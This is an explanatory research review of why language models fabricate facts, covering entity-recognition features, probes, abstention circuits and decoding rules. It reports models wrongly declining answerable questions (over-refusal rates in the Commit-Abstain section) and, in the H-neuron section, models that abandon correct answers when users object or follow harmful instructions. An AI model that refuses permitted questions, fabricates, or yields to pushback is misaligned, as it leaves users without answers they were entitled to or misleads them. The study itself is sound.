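### Guesses, and what scoring has not been shown to cause

Scott Alexander draws the same comparison with school tests in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. A pupil who hasn't studied could answer every question about an inventor with "Thomas Edison" and gain a few points. Most pupils wouldn't invent a whole essay on the cotton gin with a made-up historian as its source, because the embarrassment would outweigh the tiny chance of being right. Embarrassment doesn't deter a model. Alexander concludes that we should ask why models ever abstain, and he credits post-training for that.

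This is a helpful way to read the PGGB answers, because they no longer look like a sign of madness. But Alexander writes that pretraining rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones, and the second part is wrong. The cross-entropy loss does punish incorrect guesses. If the model had put nearly all the probability on "James" and left only 0.05 for "Rutherford", its penalty would have been 3.0 instead of 0.69. Pretraining therefore favours probabilities that match the odds. The guess appears afterwards, when the decoding rule picks one of 365 dates and the chatbot prints it without the odds. Alexander's description fits accuracy benchmarks and binary rewards much better.

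*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) is more hostile, arguing that incentives "do not provide grounding" and that fabrication is a property of the architecture. This is close to the slogan, and it is partly right, because no scoring rule can supply a birthday that the data lacks. But a system can avoid inventing a fact it doesn't have. The three-way reward cut Llama's errors by four-fifths without changing its architecture, though Llama also gave noticeably fewer right answers. The objection also does not address the first half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, that base models make errors for reasons unrelated to benchmarks.

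The argument is weakest where it moves from benchmarks to the behaviour of released chatbots. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models partly by their scores, so accuracy rankings cause models to keep guessing. This is plausible, and a related problem arises when customers choose legal research tools by accuracy alone. But the evidence consists of a survey of ten benchmarks and an experiment on which scoring rules would favour a particular method. Nobody has compared developers who used different kinds of ranking. OpenAI itself writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". It also released GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more than o4-mini and scored lower on accuracy, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure from rankings.

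Other incentives could produce the same behaviour. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer confident and fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their choices would inherit that preference and encourage fabrication even if every public benchmark penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and an incentive to answer as causes, but their theory doesn't separate the two in a given answer, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they don't separate them empirically either. Doing so would require holding the model's knowledge roughly constant while changing what an honest answer looks like, or looking inside the model for a signal that the answer is missing.

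## Two unfamiliar names and a famous one inside Claude and Gemma

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gives two very different responses to the name Michael Batkin. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continues with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. If a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and writes that it can't find a definitive record of him. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe the first case as the model operating as a base model, by which they mean only that they left out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The weights are those of the finished assistant in both cases.

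The model writes one token at a time whether it guesses or abstains, so the output reading of the slogan can't explain why it does one rather than the other. The researchers looked for an explanation in the calculations that lead to each response.

### How researchers find features and test them

As a model processes a token, it keeps a list of numbers for that token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token. Researchers can read all of them, but a number rarely means anything on its own, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts.

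A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that translates the list into more readable units. It learns to write each list x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, represented by a list of 2,304 numbers. Each a is the strength of that direction for the current token, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the squared difference between x and the sum and the number of nonzero strengths. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) uses a dictionary of 32,768 directions for a small Qwen model, with 50 active for any one token.

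These entries are called features. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it, then test the label by steering. In the simplest form of steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the list while the model runs, so that x becomes x + αd, and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

A dictionary doesn't show how one feature affects another. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace most of the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final output. They then drop the weak links and group features with similar meanings to produce a diagram called an attribution graph. The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers treat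 the graph as a hypothesis and test it by steering Claude itself.

### A feature for names that Gemma doesn't recognise

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took the first step in *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of Gemma 2. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, an open database, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. They acknowledge that a lucky guess could put an entity in the wrong group, but the sorting only had to be roughly right.

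They then looked at the features active on the last token of each name. A feature's separation score for known entities is

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

For example, a feature active on 70% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.65. The score for unknown entities reverses the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. To find features that weren't specific to films or players, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four entity types.

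The top feature for known entities is active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The top feature for unknown entities is active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". It also tended to be active on the titles of songs released after the model's training data ended.

For the steering test, they asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them without steering, and almost all of them when they added the unknown-entity feature. It declined far fewer when they instead altered the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction. Adding the unknown-entity feature also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player, and adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects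 were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features controlled whether the chat model declined to answer. Google had fine-tuned the chat model partly on examples that encourage it to decline. Ferrando and colleagues infer that this fine-tuning used a recognition mechanism the model had already developed in pretraining. If so, learning to predict text produced a signal for whether the model can recall facts about a name, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model does nothing besides predict the next token.

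The signal also seems to affect recall. Some components in the later layers copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the model writes the answer. Steering with the unknown-entity feature made these components draw less on the name, even when the name was famous.

However, a model can have an internal signal without being able to report it. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only slightly.

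### Why Claude declines to name Batkin's sport

The attribution graph for the Batkin question shows two competing pathways. Features related to sports push the model towards naming a sport, while a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards "I apologize". In other contexts, the "can't answer" features are active when the assistant corrects a user's premise or explains that it lacks information.

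The "can't answer" features activate with little input specific to Batkin. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate them directly. "Unfamiliar name" features add to the effect, and these also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the assistant declines by default, which means that a correct answer requires something to switch the default off.

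They found a likely candidate by asking the model which sport Michael Jordan plays. Features tied to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. The pathway for naming a sport then produces the answer "Basketball".

If this account is right, artificially activating the "known answer" features should make Claude make up an answer. When the researchers did this with the Batkin question, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, Claude sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

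A fabrication that happened without steering is more informative. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is famous, but Karpathy didn't write it. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who ran the study, Claude declined to name a paper.

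In the Batson case, the "can't answer" features were active and the "known answer" features were not. When the researchers turned on the "known answer" features, Claude invented an answer for Batson as well. In the Karpathy case, several of the features active for Michael Jordan were active again, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed them substantially, the "can't answer" features became stronger and Claude eventually declined. The likely explanation is that recognising Karpathy's name was enough to switch off the default, even though Claude couldn't supply a correct title.

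### What is left for prediction to explain

Lindsey and colleagues accept part of the slogan. They trace fabrication to pretraining, which rewards plausible guesses. On this account, the model guessed "Pickleball" because the sentence needed a sport and nothing indicated which one, just as DeepSeek guessed dates for Kalai's birthday.

In the chat, too, the sports features were still making a sport more likely as the answer when Claude declined. A plausible continuation was therefore available both times, and the cases differed in whether something suppressed it.

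The Karpathy answer needs two explanations, one for why Claude answered at all and one for why it chose that title. Prediction explains the title well, since a famous deep learning researcher could plausibly have written a famous deep learning paper. It doesn't explain why Claude gave a title for Karpathy and none for Batson. The difference seems to come from a misfire of a mechanism that usually prevents fabrication.

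Post-training made "I apologize" the most likely opening for the answer to the Batson question, but this doesn't explain why the apology was more likely for Batson than for Karpathy. One possible explanation is that the model recognized Karpathy's name but not Batson's.

Recognition alone can't cause the error, because the model also recognises Jordan and answers correctly about him. The error occurs when the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. This suggests that such an assistant should fabricate most about minor details of well-known people, and should abstain more often about people it has never come across. For a base model, Kalai and colleagues' singleton theorem instead suggests more errors about obscure people, so post-training may shift the errors towards familiar names. This prediction doesn't follow from the slogan alone. The evidence for it here is only one pair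 of questions, but it is easy to test on more.

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the mechanism may only use a name's familiarity to estimate what Claude is likely to know, so the study doesn't establish that Claude has much insight into its own knowledge. On that view, the Karpathy error happened because the mechanism wrongly estimated that an answer would be available, and Claude then produced a plausible guess.

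### Whether the models normally use these features

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In the entity study, the researchers expected that activating the "unfamiliar name" features in the Jordan question would make Claude decline, but apparently it wasn't enough. They also had to steer the features far beyond their ordinary strength to get interesting effects, so they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

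Strong steering may work through pathways that the model doesn't ordinarily use, so its effects don't show how the model normally works. Ferrando and colleagues steered at about twice the overall size of the residual stream, so this doubt applies to their results too.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the two Gemma features directly and began by confirming the original findings. The known-entity feature still separated known from unknown names with a score of 0.874, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the unknown-entity feature scored 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%, out of 400.

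They then changed only the feature's value on the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value the published steering reaches, far above anything they saw in ordinary use, raised abstention by 12 points.

They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one to the other. If Gemma declines because the unknown-entity feature is high, copying the high value into a question about a known entity should make Gemma decline it about as often as a question about an unknown one. Doing so reproduced only 12% of the natural difference in how often Gemma declines the two kinds of question. Copying the low value into questions about unknown entities removed 7% of that difference. For the known-entity feature, the figures were 5% and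 20%. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

Gemma was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole residual stream from the last token of the common name recovered almost all of that advantage, but copying only the known-entity feature recovered none of it. This suggests that the relevant information was present at that point in the model but was not in this feature.

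Che and Li also tried a broader measure, the average difference between the residual streams for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value for an unknown name reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, while copying the value for a known name removed 7%. In Gemma, the first reproduced 27% and the second removed 61%. Later parts of a model may compensate for a change at one token, so a small effect from removal doesn't prove that the signal is unimportant.

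These results weaken Ferrando and colleagues' account more than the one for Claude, which relies on groups of features that Che and Li didn't test. But the Claude experiments also used strong steering, so the mechanism proposed for Claude is best treated as a well-supported hypothesis. Claude shows the behaviour this mechanism is meant to explain without any steering, declining to answer about Batson and fabricating an answer about Karpathy.

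### Other models and other defaults

A model can also have a clear signal that an entity is unfamiliar and fabricate anyway. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real entities and invented ones (for example, the capital of "Norlandia"). From layer 5 onwards, a simple classifier could separate the two groups perfectly using the model's residual stream. Yet Gemma fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented entities.

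The signal a classifier picks up probably reflects familiarity, not just how odd a name sounds, because one component of the model separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly.

Galeone and colleagues compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that makes the model decline to answer. The angle between them was about 83°, almost a right angle. A second detecting direction, computed from the difference between the average residual streams for real and invented entities, separated the two groups perfectly, but steering with it made Gemma fabricate more. Tilting the first direction 15° towards the declining one worked better. It raised abstention from 40% to 73% on questions with obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% on subtler ones, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". Gemma mistakenly refused only one of 55 questions about real entities.

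They suggest that pretraining is responsible, because predicting the next token doesn't specifically train a model to link being uncertain with saying so. Consistent with this, the angle between the two directions was almost identical in the base and chat versions of Gemma. This is a more careful version of the training explanation, but the same paper contains a counterexample. Llama 3.2 1B has nearly the same angle as Gemma, yet it declined all the questions about invented entities, so the angle alone can't explain why Gemma fabricates.

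There is some evidence that the signal isn't tied to English. In the base version of Gemma, the tokens most closely aligned with the detecting direction include the Italian and French words for "unfortunately". This doesn't show that the model would recognise names equally well if the questions were in Italian or French, because it concerns words that express uncertainty.

Attempts to turn these findings into a remedy have had mixed results. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder) found directions linked to fabrication about unknown entities, and steering along them changed a model's behaviour with little disruption. *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues) proposes training the benefits of steering into the weights, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs.

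Results were less encouraging on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a feature in its middle layers that separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on how well the model chose when to decline. Switching off 200 features together had a large effect, far greater than switching off random features. But on known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and right answers fell from 8% to zero. The intervention had caused fabrication, though it would have looked like a success if judged by a statistical test alone.

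Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only as an exception, the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. Kazei put 784 factual questions to the model, including 296 about matters from before its training data ended. It answered all 296, getting 140 right and 156 wrong. Its 147 abstentions all concerned later events and nearly always opened with the words "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei searched the model's dictionary and found a feature that triggers this opening, but no comparable feature that marks a fabrication.

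Llama 3.2 3B seems closer to Claude. It declined 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined about a third of those it failed. Kazei suggests that post-training determines the default. Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught the model to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and the published report on Qwen3 describes nothing similar. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing models that differ in many other ways.

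The misfire in Claude therefore can't explain fabrication in general. One of Kazei's questions was who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else. If that model answers by default, no safeguard had to fail first. The model lacked the fact and produced a plausible name, which is close to what we would expect from the slogan.

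## Unanswerable questions that models answer anyway

Even a language model that only predicts tokens can contain signs that its answer may be wrong, though people often take "it's just next-token prediction" to mean that it can't. When a base model spreads its probability over 365 possible birthdays instead of putting most of it on one, the spread is a sign of ignorance, even though a chatbot prints a single date either way. It is less clear whether a model contains information about its errors beyond these probabilities, and whether that information affects what it writes.

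### Models that grade their own answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights, nearly all of them base models. A model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was true. The probability it gave to "True" was generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and larger models separated the two better. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. So a next-token predictor can estimate its own reliability with another token probability.

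The researchers also trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Training on trivia carried over partly to arithmetic, code and story completion, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

A model's estimate of whether it can answer a question might only measure how hard the question is in general. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pretraining data. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so at least part of the estimate was specific to the model.

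### What a probe measures

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, looked for signs of error in the models' activations. They used a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read one property from those numbers. Suppose a model correctly names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut. The researchers mark the answer as right and record h, the list of numbers that one layer holds for the token "Hartford". They do the same for many other questions, including ones the model gets wrong. The probe then estimates the chance that an answer is right as

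p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds a weight for each number in the list and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

The usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher p than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three right answers get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Halving every p would leave AUROC unchanged, so a probe can score well and still be badly calibrated.

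For Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.85 at the token that contained the answer. The best measure based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.75. For the chat version of Llama 3 8B, the probe scored 0.83 and the output probabilities 0.79, so the output already revealed most of what the probe detected.

Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some types of question, including ones that the model usually got wrong. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still consistently write a wrong one, perhaps because mechanisms that favour likely text override those that favour truth. This explanation resembles the slogan, but it assumes that the model also contains a signal of truth. The evidence is also mostly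 about recognising the right answer, which is easier than producing it, since the probe chose among answers that the model had already written.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct case, in a task with about 50 possible answers. When the model answered incorrectly, a probe on its final layer still identified the correct answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

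### The margin between answering and abstaining

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model would answer a question that its activations mark as unanswerable. The study tested ten post-trained models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion weights, on three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. In the first, the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as unsolved problems and future events. In the second, they come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer. The third has questions that require several steps of reasoning, and the unanswerable ones lack a document needed for one of the steps.

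A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues took the scores for the first token of the response and defined a margin:

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

The abstaining tokens are 17 words that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as answering. The margin is the log-probability of the most likely answering token minus that of the most likely abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full response in 97.6% of cases.

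The study used greedy decoding, so the model always began its response with the most likely token. If the slogan means that the model outputs the most likely token, it is true here, but it doesn't explain why that token begins an answer to one question and an admission of ignorance in response to another.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 pairings of model and benchmark. The models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The table shows four of the ten models.

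| Model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% |
| Phi-4 14B | 16% | 37% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% |
| Mean of all ten | 27% | 29% |

Qwen 3.5 9B answered the fewest unanswerable questions, but partly because it was reluctant to answer anything.

Some of the 27% may also be harmless, unlike an invented court case. In the first of the paper's two worked examples, the question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark treats this as an open research problem, and Llama 3.2 3B replied that they could, which is overconfident at worst. In the second, a passage states that many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, and the question is whose key figures did return. Ministral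 3B corrected the false premise by replying, "Labour's key figures did not return."

### Early commitment and late correction

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the researchers can treat the margin as a sum of separate contributions. On the multiple sclerosis question, Llama's margin was 7.94. The MLP sublayer in layer 19 alone contributed 8.27, and the other components contributed a total of −0.33, very slightly favoring abstention.

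To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each candidate that could scale its output down to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while an added pressure pushed either all the gates open or all of them closed. Gates on components that made little difference moved in the direction of the pressure. If a gate stayed open under pressure to close, the researchers classed its component as commitment-promoting, and if it stayed closed under pressure to open, as abstention-promoting. Together these components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

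The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier. In the first 70% of a model's layers, they outnumber the abstention-promoting ones by 2.5 to 1 on average. The running total of contributions rises towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model goes on to decline, and then drops sharply. When the model answers such a question, the total keeps rising for longer before it drops. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the signal to abstain is present but often too late and too weak to overturn the earlier commitment.

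Their interventions support this only in part. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models declined more questions of both kinds without getting better at distinguishing them.

Removing components gave results that matched expectations less well. Removing the abstention-promoting components should make models answer more often, and on average it did. But this average depends on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, about as many responses changed from abstaining to answering as from answering to abstaining. Removing the commitment-promoting components should make models abstain more, but it mostly made them answer more.

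The labels may be part of the problem because they reflect how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component can count as abstention-promoting even if it pushes towards answering both kinds. The study is good evidence that a small part of each model carries much of the information about answerability, but weaker evidence for an early push followed by a late correction.

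The separate contributions of the circuit's components are useful, however. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to use them to judge whether a question was answerable. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of the margin, and it cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Some of the gain could come from a better cut-off than zero, but AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also rose from 0.782 to 0.864. A similar network that read the same number of components from outside the circuit was right only 69.4% of the time. On two benchmarks that the first network hadn't trained on, it beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

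This suggests that information gets lost when the model adds the contributions together, because one large contribution can hide many smaller ones in the opposite direction. But the study covers only questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text, and the wording of the question or the text can reveal this. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions such as when someone was born, which look the same whether or not the model has learned the answer.

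### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can show that activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses it. Training fits the probe's weights to the researcher's labels, and the model's later layers may weight the same activations differently. Suppose one activation were high for every right answer and low for every wrong one, but every later component multiplied it by zero. A probe could use that activation to detect errors perfectly, even though it would have no effect on the response.

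*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes between what a probe can decode and what causes a model's output. It applies this distinction to models told to answer incorrectly, whose output a probe can predict from the middle layers. Gemma's known-entity feature is another example, since changing it within its natural range barely affected how often Gemma declined to answer.

The signal may not be specific to the model that wrote the answer. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects unsupported statements from the activations of a different model that reads the text. This isn't very surprising, because the task is to check an answer against a supplied document, which any competent reader could do. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), a study of 12 models, also finds that some of what probes pick up comes from the generated answer itself and doesn't depend on information flowing from the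 question. But *HACK* (2025) reports that probes detect a model's fabrications better after training on that model's own errors than on generic examples. So probes seem to pick up both how plausible an answer looks and how the particular model produced it.

### The search for hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a tiny set of neurons both predicts fabrication and affects the behaviour behind it. A neuron here is a single unit inside an MLP sublayer. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the answer, then trained a probe with a penalty that forces most of its weights to zero. The neurons that kept a positive weight, typically fewer than one in 1,000, are the H-neurons.

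Using only these neurons, the probe for Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified 82.7% of trivia answers, 74.3% of biomedical answers, and 96.7% of answers about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. Probes using the same number of random neurons correctly classified 68.4%, 66.9% and 69.6%. The method failed on made-up things in Llama 3.1 8B, where the probe using H-neurons was right 43.1% of the time and the probe using random neurons 50.6%.

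The researchers then multiplied the activity of the H-neurons by up to three. The models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that inventing an answer is one way of complying.

The H-neurons also predicted errors in the base models, and post-training changed them little. The researchers therefore trace them to pretraining, and they blame next-token prediction for rewarding fluent text whether or not it is true. Finding the neurons in a base model is good evidence of when they arose, but it doesn't show that the prediction objective made them promote fabrication, since everything in a base model comes from pretraining, including whatever lets it answer correctly.

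Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two small models. Detection still worked, with AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the model and dataset. But of the 22 neurons they selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one of them arbitrarily, so the selected neurons aren't a unique location for fabrication.

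Silencing the selected neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, a small effect and not clearly an improvement. The scoring counted refusals as errors, so the drop may include questions the model began to decline. Cavus and colleagues also cite an older warning about the method, that probes can reach high accuracy even on random control tasks.

### Probes on new data

A general signal of error should work on any subject. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron probes on six domains in five models. The mean AUROC was 0.783 when probes were tested on the domain they were trained on, but only 0.563 on a different domain. They conclude that fabrication has no universal neural signature. The test is severe, because the domains include judging the sentiment of financial statements and spotting security flaws in code. Wrong answers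 on those tasks are misjudgements, and there is no particular reason to expect a probe for invented facts to detect them.

Orgad and colleagues found a similar limit across ten datasets. A probe trained on one dataset seldom outperformed the model's output probabilities on another. The exceptions were mainly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

Probes can also score well by detecting something other than truth. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a popular dataset with three tasks. When LLaMA-2 7B turned structured data into prose, 86% of its responses contained a hallucination, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries. Flagging every structured-data response and no others achieved an AUROC of 0.712, while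 the best published detector in the comparison reached 0.746. When the researchers trained probes on this dataset and tested them on another, the probes performed close to chance.

Some methods generalize better. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how activations change from layer to layer and keeps an AUROC of at least 0.66 on datasets it wasn't trained on. That is better than chance, but at 0.66 the probe still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a third of pairs.

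### Wrong answers that look like recall

Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name appears so often alongside Chicago that a model may give Chicago as his birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that this error looks much the same inside the model as a correct statement about him. In both cases the model draws on a strong association with his name.

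LLaMA-3 8B completed 12,293 factual sentences, 3,506 of them correctly. For each error, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated, meaning that it relied on something the model had learned about the subject. This gave 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table shows the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers.

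| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

The attention result follows partly from the method, because the researchers had sorted the errors by how much they depended on attention to the name. The other rows are better evidence, but the 0.69 there is still above chance, so the activations contain some information about truth beyond whether the model is recalling something.

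The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had been getting right. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones. They conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge about the subject, and are a much weaker sign of whether the result is true. Claude's mistake about Andrej Karpathy fits this account, since Claude recognised the name and gave a title connected with the field.

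Orgad and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They trained probes to recognise different patterns of error across repeated attempts at a trivia question. The probes' AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.90 for questions to which a model gave more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 when it kept giving the same wrong answer.

A probe can usually find an internal sign of unassociated errors, so the belief that a model has no internal sign of being wrong is most mistaken about them. The belief is closer to the truth for errors like the one about Obama's birthplace. These are also the errors that the training reading of the slogan explains best, because the misleading association is in the text that the model learned to predict.

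Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. They made up about 29% of LLaMA's errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, compared with about 1% on the least viewed. A detector built on these signals would miss a larger share of the errors about well-known people, whom users are probably more likely to ask about.

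## The same question under different decoding rules

Taken literally, the slogan means that a model makes things up because its decoding rule always picks the most likely token. If so, the model should fabricate less under a rule that allows less likely tokens. An operator can test this by changing the rule without changing the model's weights.

### Four decoding rules

Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws one at random, and a lower temperature T favours the likelier tokens. If the model gives token i a raw score of zᵢ, the probability of drawing it is

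pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 these are the model's ordinary probabilities. The formula can't divide by zero, so "temperature zero" in practice means greedy decoding.

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total p, often 0.9, and draws only from that group. Beam search tracks several partial texts at once, extends each, and keeps the ones with the highest overall probability.

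Beam search can find a more probable text that greedy decoding misses. If token A has a probability of 0.40 and its best continuation has 0.5, while token B has 0.35 and its best continuation has 0.9, greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with a probability of 0.20. A search with two beams keeps both tokens and finds the text that starts with B, which has a probability of 0.315.

This matters for fabrication when one possible answer is "I don't know." Suppose a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over 365 dates, so each date has a probability of about 0.002. The table shows how often the model would invent a date under each rule, assuming "I don't know" and each date are single tokens.

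| Decoding rule | Answer starts with the date itself | Every dated answer starts with "On" |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 70% | 70% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 1.5% | 84% |
| Beam search, two beams | 0% | 0% |

In the middle column, greedy decoding prevents the fabrication because it always writes the most likely token. In the last column, the dates all start with "On", so their combined probability gives that word 0.7 against 0.3 for "I don't know", and greedy decoding produces a date. The most likely complete answer is still "I don't know", which beam search finds. Nguyen and colleagues measured this kind of margin between answering and abstaining tokens.

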